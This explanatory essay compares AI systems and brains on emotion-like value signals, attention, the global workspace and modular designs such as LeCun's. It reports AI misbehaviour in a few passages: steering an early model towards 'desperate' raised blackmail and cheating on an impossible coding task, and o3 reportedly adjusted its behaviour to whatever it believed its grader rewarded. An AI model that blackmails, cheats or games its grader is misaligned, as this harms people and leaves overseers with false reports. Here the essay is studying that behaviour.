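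The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. When the researchers strengthened one of these vectors while the model read an option, the model became more likely to choose that option. This is evidence that the representations contribute to the model's evaluations and don't just accompany them.

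In tests, strengthening "desperate" also made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on an impossible programming task, while strengthening "calm" made it less likely to do either. The reasoning that accompanied the extra cheating was sometimes composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation. The blackmail tests used an early version of the model, and Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way.

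None of these vectors estimates total future reward, so they are not a value function. They mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to Claude's own. Anthropic did not find that they track Claude's emotional state persistently. An animal's hunger, by contrast, lasts until the animal eats, whatever else it is thinking about. A language model can get a similar effect by rereading earlier parts of the conversation, but then the lasting record is in the text.

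The model learned the vectors largely from its initial training on human writing, which contains many examples of what frightened or desperate people do. It may therefore behave as a desperate character would, much as it negotiated on behalf of Mara the bicycle seller. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor and says the results don't show whether it feels anything. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about computations in brains. The representations can explain the model's choices without settling either question, because they respond to danger and change what the model does.

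### Patients who reason well and decide badly

The best-known argument that good reasoning isn't enough comes from neurology. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. They performed normally on the usual tests of intelligence, language, memory and logic, but they planned their days badly, chose unsuitable friends and business partners, and lost money and social standing.

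*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes a man known as EVR, who had a tumour removed at 35. He had been prudent and responsible, but after the operation he lost his job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, ended a long marriage and eventually moved in with his parents. He still scored normally or better on almost every standard test.

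Damasio noticed that these patients also showed little emotion in situations that would normally provoke it. He proposed that emotions help people decide in the following way:

1. Experience links a kind of situation with the bodily state that accompanied it, such as the tension of a past loss.
2. When a similar situation comes up, the brain reactivates that state. It can change the body itself, or it can produce the corresponding brain activity directly, as if the body had changed.
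3. The reactivated state marks an option as good or bad, sometimes without the person noticing, so that they can reject or accept it before working through the details.

Without these markers, Damasio wrote, the options become "virtually equalized", and the person has to reason slowly through many possible outcomes. A planner without a value function has much the same problem.

Experimenters tested the idea with a gambling game. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and their skin begins to conduct electricity slightly better, a sign of arousal, just before they draw from one. Patients with ventromedial damage don't show this response and keep drawing from the bad decks, some even after working out which ones are bad. In another experiment that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients kept choosing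 foods they had already eaten their fill of. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants fails the same kind of test.

The evidence that the patients make poor decisions is stronger than the evidence for Damasio's explanation of them. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several tests with skin measurements that failed to support the explanation. It also describes an earlier experiment in which healthy people played the gambling game well although their skin responses didn't distinguish the good decks from the bad. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that once the brain has worked out whether to do something, sending the result through the body and measuring it again would only add delay and noise.

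The damage may have affected more than evaluation. Schneider and Koenigs report that such patients also have trouble thinking of workable options and imagining the future, and that the evidence is mixed on how much their emotions are blunted. A person who can't picture being bankrupt may take foolish risks even if the thought of bankruptcy would frighten them.

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions adjust a person's value function in a way that evolution has built in, and that people may need this to be effective. He thought a language model might pick up something equivalent from human text, but he wasn't certain.

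*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the injury might have damaged the man's thinking as well as his emotions, so the case is weaker evidence about emotion in particular. It still suggests that someone can know a great deal about a decision's consequences without being guided by that knowledge. Something has to connect that knowledge to the decision, but a trained network could contain the connection in its parameters, as a policy with good values does.

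### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man proposed building machines that must keep themselves intact. Such a machine would have a soft body that can be damaged, along with sensors to register its condition. Its basic task would be to keep that condition within the limits it needs to survive, as an animal regulates its temperature. It would then evaluate other things by how they affect it.

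The corridor robot shows when such a concern changes behaviour. Suppose we remove the penalty of −10. In cell 2 with one unit of battery, going right is now worth 0 and going left is still worth 0.66. The robot therefore protects itself by recharging even without the penalty, because it can't reach the parcel if it is stranded.

With three units of charge, the robot has just enough to reach the parcel, where its battery dies. Without the penalty, going right is worth 0.81, so the robot fetches the parcel anyway. With the penalty, going right would earn 1 − 10 = −9 on the third move, which is worth 0.81 × −9 = −7.29 in cell 2, so the robot goes left and charges first. A separate stake in survival matters most when the machine could achieve its other goal by sacrificing itself. But here the stake is only a number in the reward, and training in a simulation could produce the same policy without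 any battery.

Sutskever offered a better reason for building in a few basic concerns. He said that emotions are simple compared with what people learn, and that simple signals remain useful in a very wide range of situations, including ones that never arose during evolution. A low-battery signal, for example, means trouble in any corridor. His counterexample was hunger, which evolved when food was scarce and now misleads people surrounded by food.

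Damasio's own hypothesis gives some reason to doubt that a vulnerable body is necessary. In his 1996 paper, he suggested that adults may use the "as if" route, which bypasses the body, more often than the route through it. If a simulated bodily state can mark an option as dangerous, a machine may only need to represent a body. Man and Damasio could reply that the simulation works in people because they learned what the states mean by having a real body. But the body would then be needed for training, and a trained network might do without it.

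### Representing a stake and having one

Some philosophers object that all these systems only represent things as important, while nothing is important to the systems themselves. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world itself. A system with judgment would care whether its representations were true, because it would care about the things they represent.

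When Claude's "afraid" vector responds to a user's overdose, the danger is to the user, and the model loses nothing if the user dies. The model's capacity to care in some further sense may depend on whether it has experiences, which these experiments don't address. It is easier to investigate whether the model's behaviour depends on having something to lose.

A real stake, such as a battery that can run out, affects a robot's behaviour only if it changes the inputs, the training or the machinery that does the computing. Two corridor robots might have the same network, but one runs on a real battery and the other is plugged into the wall, with a program that counts down an imaginary battery and stops the motors at zero. As long as both networks receive the same inputs, the robots make the same moves, because a fixed mapping gives the same output for the same input. A failing battery might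 slow the first robot's processor and make the robot clumsy, but an engineer could imitate this in the second robot.

Having a real stake in the outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for evaluating well, at least within a particular domain. AlphaZero evaluates chess positions extremely well, although losing a game does it no harm. EVR had a great deal at stake in his own decisions, but he still chose badly and lost much of what he had.

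Smith's idea of caring about the world suggests a test that can tell systems apart. A planner that tries to keep the robot's gauge high and one that tries to keep its battery charged will behave alike while the gauge is accurate. But suppose the robot finds a switch that makes the gauge read eight without charging the battery. The first planner will flip the switch, while the second will leave it alone and may even avoid anything that could make the gauge inaccurate.

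Language models face a similar choice when they can satisfy a grader without doing the task. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested changed its behaviour to suit whatever it believed the grader rewarded, which is closer to pursuing a high battery reading than to keeping the battery charged. In the trials that Turner cited, Claude almost never tried to rewrite its own reward function, even when prompted towards doing so. A vulnerable body wouldn't determine which of these a machine pursues. A robot that depends on its battery could still flip the switch that changes the reading and then run out of power. A robot plugged into the wall could leave the switch alone if its training had taught it to plan for the charge rather than the reading.

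<!-- Note for the editor: S12 is not used. The refusal of the arXiv copy, with its instruction not to look elsewhere, appears to cover the same paper on this site, and the researcher's question about it is unanswered. The emotion study is told from Anthropic's own summary (S13) instead, so the requested Elo figures and the correlation coefficients are left out. -->

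## How a system selects what to attend to

A low battery reading affects a robot's behaviour only if the robot uses it to choose its next move. The corridor robot can use both of its inputs for every choice, but a robot with a camera has to be selective. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, but it differs in important ways from the usual meaning of the word.

### What attention weights do

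At each position in a text, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To decide how much to take from position j, it compares the current query with the key at j:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here sⱼ is a score, wⱼ is the attention weight, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d.

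In the sentence "The parcel wouldn't fit in the locker because it was too big," the scores at the word "big" might be 2 for "parcel", 1 for "locker" and 0 for "because", ignoring the other words. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 6, 3 and 0, the output is 4.7, a blend of all three. Multiplying the scores by four changes the weights to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, so the output becomes 5.9 and comes almost entirely from "parcel". Training can do this by making the queries or keys larger.

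Within each attention head, the weights add up to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. Each head has its own parameters for computing queries, keys and values, so different heads can give the most weight to different tokens. A model with 60 layers and 64 heads per layer computes 3,840 weighted mixtures of values for every token.

Human selective attention has a limited capacity. In one experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A standard transformer does the same arithmetic whatever its attention weights are, so a weight near zero does not free computation for use elsewhere.

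Selective attention also depends on the task, and so can attention weights. Each position in a language model draws only on earlier ones, so an instruction placed before a passage can change how the model processes every word of it, while one placed afterwards can only change what the model retrieves from it. Finally, an urgent event can interrupt a person in the middle of a thought, whereas new input can't enter a forward pass that has already begun.

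### Gates

Other networks have components designed specifically to control what enters memory. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a recurrent network called long short-term memory. In its usual modern form, each memory cell c changes as follows:

c ← f × c + i × g

The number g is new content. The input gate i determines how much of it to store, and the forget gate f determines how much of the old content to keep. Both gates range from 0 to 1, and the network computes them from its current input and previous output.

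A memory cell like this could stop the corridor robot from dithering. When the robot reaches the parcel in cell 5, it sets f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, so c becomes 1. On the way back it sets f = 1 and i = 0, so c stays at 1 whatever else it senses. At the charger, it sets both gates to 0, which clears the memory. With c as a third input, the policy can output different actions in cell 4 depending on whether the robot already has the parcel.

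Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed in 2006 that the brain has gates of this kind. In their model, the prefrontal cortex holds the contents of working memory, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control when new contents replace them. A "Go" signal opens the gate to one part of the memory, while a "NoGo" signal keeps it closed. Signals modelled on dopamine strengthen the gating decisions that lead to reward, so the model learns what to remember much as it would learn which way to move.

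The model learned a task that requires it to detect targets in a stream of digits and letters. After a 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and after a 2, it is a B followed by a Y. The system has to remember the last digit for a long time while constantly replacing the last letter, so one gate for the whole memory isn't enough. The model's performance compared well with that of networks trained by backpropagation.

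In both designs, people chose to include gates, but training determined when they open. Nobody wrote a rule for what to remember, so the gates are extra architecture only in a limited sense.

### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, concerns selection for the whole brain. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version based on neurons. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache explain that vision, language and movement each depend on specialised circuits that work quickly, in parallel and largely independently. The workspace broadcasts a selected piece of information to all of these circuits, so a person can talk about it, reason with it or act on it.

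This process has two measurable signs. The first is ignition, in which activity suddenly spreads through the brain and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to notice. Activity from a weaker stimulus soon dies away, and a stimulus at the threshold only sometimes causes ignition. The second sign is a bottleneck, in which attending to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another.

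Some AI researchers have built a similar bottleneck into networks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Claude, which has no component designed for that purpose.

### Reading words the model hasn't said

People can usually put a conscious thought into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works like this:

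1. Record the activations h at one layer and one position while the model reads a text.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in h would alter the final layer's activations at that position and at each later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over a thousand texts.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by this average and apply the model's normal output step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

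In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here ℓ is the layer, t and t′ are positions, and norm rescales the numbers. W_U is the model's output matrix, and softmax is the same formula that turns scores into attention weights.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect specific to one text. If a pattern of activity raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in one text and 0.3 in another, its average effect is 0.4. If a pattern raises the score by 0.5 in one text and lowers it by 0.5 in another, its average effect is zero, so the lens gives it no weight.

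The result is one direction in the space of activations for each token. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, stresses that the same units also carry everything else the model represents, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

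When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

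### Swapping Spanish for French

In a more revealing experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that never named the language they were written in. While the model read a question about the passage, they swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another language.

| Task with a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
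| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language on nearly every trial, but it had little effect on how the model continued the text or whether it detected the foreign sentence. The language's name appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence there doesn't prove that the model uses it.

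In another experiment, the task determined whether information entered the J-space at all. Claude first continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. The lens showed almost no numbers while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed F to S. Claude had the information in every case, but the information entered the J-space only when Claude had to report it or reason with it. Attention weights alone don't show this kind of selection.

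Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest version of this treatment, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

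The J-space typically holds about 25 active directions and never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, though *J-Space* points out that variance isn't a measure of information. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part, at equal strength, with those of another concept. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

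Some attention heads seem to specialise in passing J-space contents between positions. Researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while Claude read a question about whether someone had inserted a thought. Claude named the word in 54 per cent of trials. Disabling the 1 per cent of heads that best relay these contents reduced this to 9 per cent, and changed Claude's ordinary next-word predictions at only 5 per cent of positions. Disabling random heads didn't reduce how often Claude named the word.

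### Holding a thought and avoiding a word

Claude can also change what is in its J-space when asked. Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" was the top word in a range of layers. When they asked it to calculate 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Telling Claude to ignore an idea made the idea appear less often than telling Claude to think about it, but more often than not mentioning it.

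Dehaene and Naccache describe a test in which an instruction can conflict with the obvious answer. A passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. Claude was told either to name the implied concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the direction for the implied concept from the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say it under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but made it fail about five times as often to avoid the word when told to name something else. The early representation therefore seems to help the model hold back an answer it would otherwise give.

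These experiments show that the task affects what Claude makes available for reasoning, although its designers built no component for this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space emerged on its own during training. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a model trained only to predict text, before any training as an assistant. They don't yet know what causes a representation to enter it.

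### How close is this to a human workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark. They see close matches with the theory in the contents that Claude can report, their use in many different tasks, and the division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. They also describe several differences:

| | Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none | Partly similar, but not fully demonstrated |
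| Capacity | One thing at a time, with three or four items in working memory | About 25 directions, but far fewer separate ideas |
| Activity | Loops in the brain sustain it | It runs through the layers once for each token |
| Body | It has a location and can produce pain and pleasure | None |
| Lasting memory | Experiences leave long-term memories | Conversations don't change the parameters |

The entry on suddenness reflects an experiment that Gurnee and colleagues added after Dehaene and Naccache's first draft. They blended the input numbers for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations shifted roughly in proportion to the blend. From just over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two. This resembles ignition, but choosing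 between two strong signals is different from failing to register a weak one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the images' contents enter the J-space suddenly.

The figure of 25 probably overstates the capacity, because several directions can describe the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read the first few, including some it hadn't yet reached. The model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering each animal.

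Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers may perform some of the functions of the brain's loops, and that feeding the output back in creates a longer loop. They connect Claude's lack of a body and lasting memory mainly with its lack of a continuous self. A system without a body or lasting memory could still select information well. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

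### Replications and criticism

Neel Nanda, who worked on the second Othello study and leads a research team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space" and that the J-lens gives a rough view of it, but takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. Swaps only weakly affected what Qwen reported, and groups of layers were less clearly divided. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the results didn't show that Qwen was reasoning through the step.

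The mathematics of the lens explains some of the findings. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, last over many tokens and stay the same in different contexts. The lens therefore tends to find influential directions, so their wide influence is weaker evidence for a workspace than it first appears. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the lens as an estimate of what the model will output soon. The Spanish–French result is harder to explain in these ways, because the same swap changed some answers but not others.

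The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the connection with consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that a workspace theory reduced to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he also found no clear division into sensory, workspace and motor layers when he ran Anthropic's code on open models. These are good reasons not to treat the J-space as a detector of consciousness. They are weaker objections to the claim about selection, because the directions that affect speech might not have affected silent reasoning.

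However, a decision can also depend on activations outside the J-space. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to accept or reject something. Swapping the J-space part of its activations left the acceptance rate between 45 and 47 per cent, while swapping only the rest reduced it to zero. The J-space also holds more than a list of topics. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found that removing the strongest J-lens directions from the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT made it worse at tracking which thing filled which role, and that removing random directions did less damage.

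Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured how sharply linguistic information emerges across the layers of 11 models. The transitions were almost twice as steep in transformers as in state-space models, which keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of accessing each one directly. But ignition requires that a slightly stronger input suddenly cause the network to use information it would otherwise leave unused, and a sharp change between layers doesn't establish that this happens.

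### Where to look next

Besides attending to parts of a given input, a system that acts can choose its next input by turning a camera, opening a file or asking a question. In 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues built a network that processed only a small patch of an image in detail and chose where to look next. They trained those choices by reinforcement learning, because each glimpse is an action whose benefit may come later. A policy can therefore learn to direct its attention in this sense, if a loop returns what it finds as new input.

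The system also has to decide when to stop looking. Suppose the corridor robot has to choose between two corridors, and the parcel is equally likely to be in either. Its reward is 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. Each look reduces the reward by 0.04 and indicates the correct corridor 80 per cent of the time, independently of earlier looks.

A robot that considers only the immediate benefit of each look will stop too early. One look raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, so it is worthwhile. A second look alone leaves the average chance at 0.8, because the robot's choice stays the same if the two looks agree, and its chance falls back to 0.5 if they disagree. But if the robot can take a third look whenever the first two disagree, its chance rises to 0.896. This takes 2.32 looks on average. After a deduction of 0.04 per look, the expected result is 0.896 − 0.093 = 0.80, compared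 with 0.76 for stopping after one.

A network can learn to stop at the right time. In 2016, Alex Graves gave a recurrent network an extra output that determined how many steps of computation to spend on each input, and training penalised extra steps. Language models stop by producing a special token. Training doesn't guarantee that they will stop at the right time. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure its blocks again, but then built the towers without doing so.

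Whether a system can drop a task for something more urgent depends partly on the surrounding program. The corridor robot reads its battery before every move, so a low reading can always turn it back. Suppose a language model is writing a 2,000-token report when a smoke alarm goes off. If the program adds the alarm to the text at once, the next pass can respond to it, and the network can judge its urgency, as Claude's "afraid" vector did with the overdose. If the program waits until the report is finished, no choice of θ will let the network respond sooner. In Yann LeCun's proposed design, a separate module called the configurator sets priorities, whereas a simple loop that checks for new input before each token leaves this to the trained network.

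### The frame problem

Early AI researchers found it surprisingly hard to tell a machine what to ignore. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which arises when a program reasons about actions in formal logic. A rule that moving right changes the robot's position doesn't imply that the parcel keeps its colour or that the charger stays where it is. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write almost 100,000 statements about things that don't change. Logicians eventually found ways to express the general rule that facts stay the same unless an action changes them.

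Philosophers also used the name "frame problem" for a broader problem about relevance. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second robot that checks all the consequences of its actions. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as the robot starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. A third robot labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb explodes while the robot is still listing irrelevant ones.

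That last robot fails because it has to think about each fact before it can ignore it. A transformer instead computes a score for every position in its context in parallel, and positions with low scores contribute almost nothing. With 100,000 tokens, each attention head computes 100,000 scores for a new token, which is routine for modern hardware. Shanahan and Baars gave a similar answer for the brain in 2005. They argued that the problem looks hopeless if one central process has to examine every fact in turn, but not if many specialised processes work at once and compete for access to a global workspace.

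Training can give a model a good general sense of what is relevant, which lets it judge relevance quickly but sometimes wrongly. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, picked up keys that were of no use in its grid, apparently because keys usually matter in games.

### Can relevance be computed?

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024) that no algorithm can fully solve this problem. They use the term relevance realisation for the ability to pick out what matters in a situation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

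1. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with a fixed set of possible inputs and rules for handling them.
2. Living things face a world that doesn't come divided up in this way.
3. To turn a real situation into a well-defined problem, something has to pick out what is relevant.
4. An algorithm for doing this would need its own well-defined problem, so something would already have had to pick out what was relevant to that.

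Jaeger and colleagues think living things escape the regress because they constantly build and maintain themselves. An organism that fails to do so dies, so some things matter to it before it has formulated any problem. They hold that no formal model can completely capture this process, and that present AI systems therefore work only on problems people have already framed for them.

One reply to the claim that relevance "can't be computed" is that it may set too high a standard. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether a given line will ever affect the output. But nobody has shown that people can do this either. An algorithm that judges relevance well most of the time would be enough to match human performance, and the regress argument doesn't rule one out.

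Another reply starts from the earlier result that the best policy is a function. For given sensors, actions and goals, and a run of limited length, some mapping selects information as well as any system could. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that this assumes what needs explaining, because someone has already chosen the sensors and goals. That is true of the corridor robot. But people are also born with eyes and hunger that evolution produced, so starting with fixed equipment can't by itself prevent a system from judging relevance.

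Fixed sensors also restrict what a system can discover much less than the regress argument suggests. People have no sense that detects radioactivity, but the physicist Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896 because uranium salts had darkened a photographic plate wrapped in black paper. He could see the dark patch, and a camera with a fixed number of pixels could record it too. The hard part is treating the patch as a clue rather than a spoiled plate, and the regress argument doesn't show that a trained network couldn't learn to do that.

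## Designs that give motivation and control their own modules

Training can produce value estimates and selective attention in a network that has no component designed for either. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describe minds with more built-in structure. They disagree about how much of that structure designers or evolution must supply and how much the system can learn.

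The corridor robot can show how their designs differ. Suppose it is in cell 3 with five units of battery left, one too few to fetch the parcel from cell 5 and return to the charger in cell 1. It needs to recharge first.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a system with six modules:

| Module | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
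| Perception | Sensor signals | An estimate of the present situation, such as the robot's cell and battery level |
| World model | That estimate and a proposed series of moves | The predicted situation after each move |
| Cost | Present and predicted situations | A single number, which the system tries to keep low |
| Actor | The cost of each proposal | Better proposals, and finally a move for the motors |
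| Short-term memory | Situations and their costs | Past situations and costs, for making predictions and for training |
| Configurator | Information from all the other modules | Settings that prepare them for the task |

The cost module supplies the motivation. LeCun compares its output to discomfort and calculates it by adding up two kinds of terms:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

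The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers fix in advance and training can't change. LeCun suggests terms for low battery, excessive force and dangerous heat, and others that would make a robot seek new experiences or find people's pain unpleasant. The TC terms belong to a trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the task.

In the corridor robot example, the intrinsic cost is hunger, measured as the number of units missing from the robot's battery. The configurator directs the robot to the parcel by giving a weight of 1 to a trainable term that measures the robot's distance from cell 5. The actor considers two moves at a time, and the system adds the costs of the two predicted situations.

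| Plan | Hunger after each move | Distance after each move | Total cost if hunger has weight 2 | Total cost if hunger has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 4, then 0 | 3, then 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Right, right | 4, then 5 | 1, then 0 | 19 | 10 |

When hunger has a weight of 2, the robot goes to the charger. When the weight is 1, it goes to the parcel and arrives with three units left, one too few to get home.

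The critic can prevent this mistake by predicting later intrinsic costs. Suppose the robot has reached cell 5 with three units before, and three moves later it was stranded in cell 2 with a hunger of 8. The memory has stored both situations, and training adjusts the critic to reduce

(IC(later situation) − TC(earlier situation))²

The critic therefore learns to output about 8 for cell 5 with three units. For a robot leaving the charger with a full battery, the hunger three moves later is only 3. Adding these predictions to the last column gives 14 for going left and 18 for going right. The robot now recharges first, although it still looks only two moves ahead.

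This kind of planning is slow and uses the system's only world model, so the system can plan just one complex task at a time. In LeCun's design, the system can therefore train a policy to copy its plans. The trained policy outputs actions directly, without using the world model or the cost module.

The configurator is the least developed part. LeCun wants it because one adjustable world model needs less hardware than a separate model for every task, and can apply what it learned in one task to another. These reasons don't show that a single learned mapping couldn't do the same job. He also suggests that the configurator could work by adding tokens to a transformer's input, which would make its output much like a prompt. But he calls it "the most mysterious" module and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn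 and reason* (2022) also listed the training of the critic and the use of the memory among the details still to settle.

### Guardrails

In his April 2026 lecture, LeCun described the agents his company wants to build as "controllable and safe". The safety comes from guardrail costs, which the planner adds to the task cost for every predicted situation along the way.

Suppose the robot is at the charger and someone is repairing the floor in cell 4. A guardrail might add 1,000 to the cost of any situation where the robot shares a cell with a person. Every plan that reaches the parcel now costs over 1,000, so the robot stays near the charger until the person leaves. The user can ask for a different parcel without affecting this rule, because the task and the guardrail are separate terms in the cost.

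This is an advantage over a policy that has learned to avoid people only through rewards. Such a policy may have no separate rule that an engineer could check or protect when retraining it for a new task.

The protection is incomplete because, in the formula above, the configurator could almost switch off an intrinsic cost by giving it a tiny weight, even though the cost itself can't change. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including any guardrails, hard to control. He would rather confine the flexible adjustments to the critic.

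The fast policy leaves another gap. It copies plans that satisfied the guardrails, but no guardrail checks the actions it produces. If nobody was in the corridor when the planner made those plans, the policy may have learned the route to the parcel but not to stop for people. LeCun's design allows the robot to use the policy's output as an initial plan and run the planner on it before moving. That would restore the check but lose some of the policy's speed.

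### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) presents a theory that divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks future AI may have a similar structure. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless at first, and become useful as it learns during the animal's life.

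The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits are mostly innate and contain rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps". It also sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks this is how similar learning algorithms can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a person who wants high status.

Innate circuits can't refer directly to what an animal has learned. The genome can't specify a reward for paying off a debt, because it doesn't know which of a person's neurons will come to represent debt. Byrnes proposes that trained predictors bridge this gap:

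1. The Learning Subsystem produces a thought, such as a plan to eat some cake.
2. Hundreds or thousands of predictors use the activity that makes up this thought to estimate what the Steering Subsystem will soon register, such as a sweet taste or pain.
3. Innate circuits combine these estimates with the state of the body and judge the thought good or bad.
4. A good thought lasts and can control the muscles. A bad one gives way to another thought.
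5. The Steering Subsystem's later signals correct the predictors.

A robot built this way could have a learned part that proposes "go left" or "go right" and predictors that estimate the chances of charging soon and of reaching the parcel soon. A fixed circuit reads the battery level b and scores each proposal:

score = (8 − b) × chance of charging + 2 × chance of reaching the parcel

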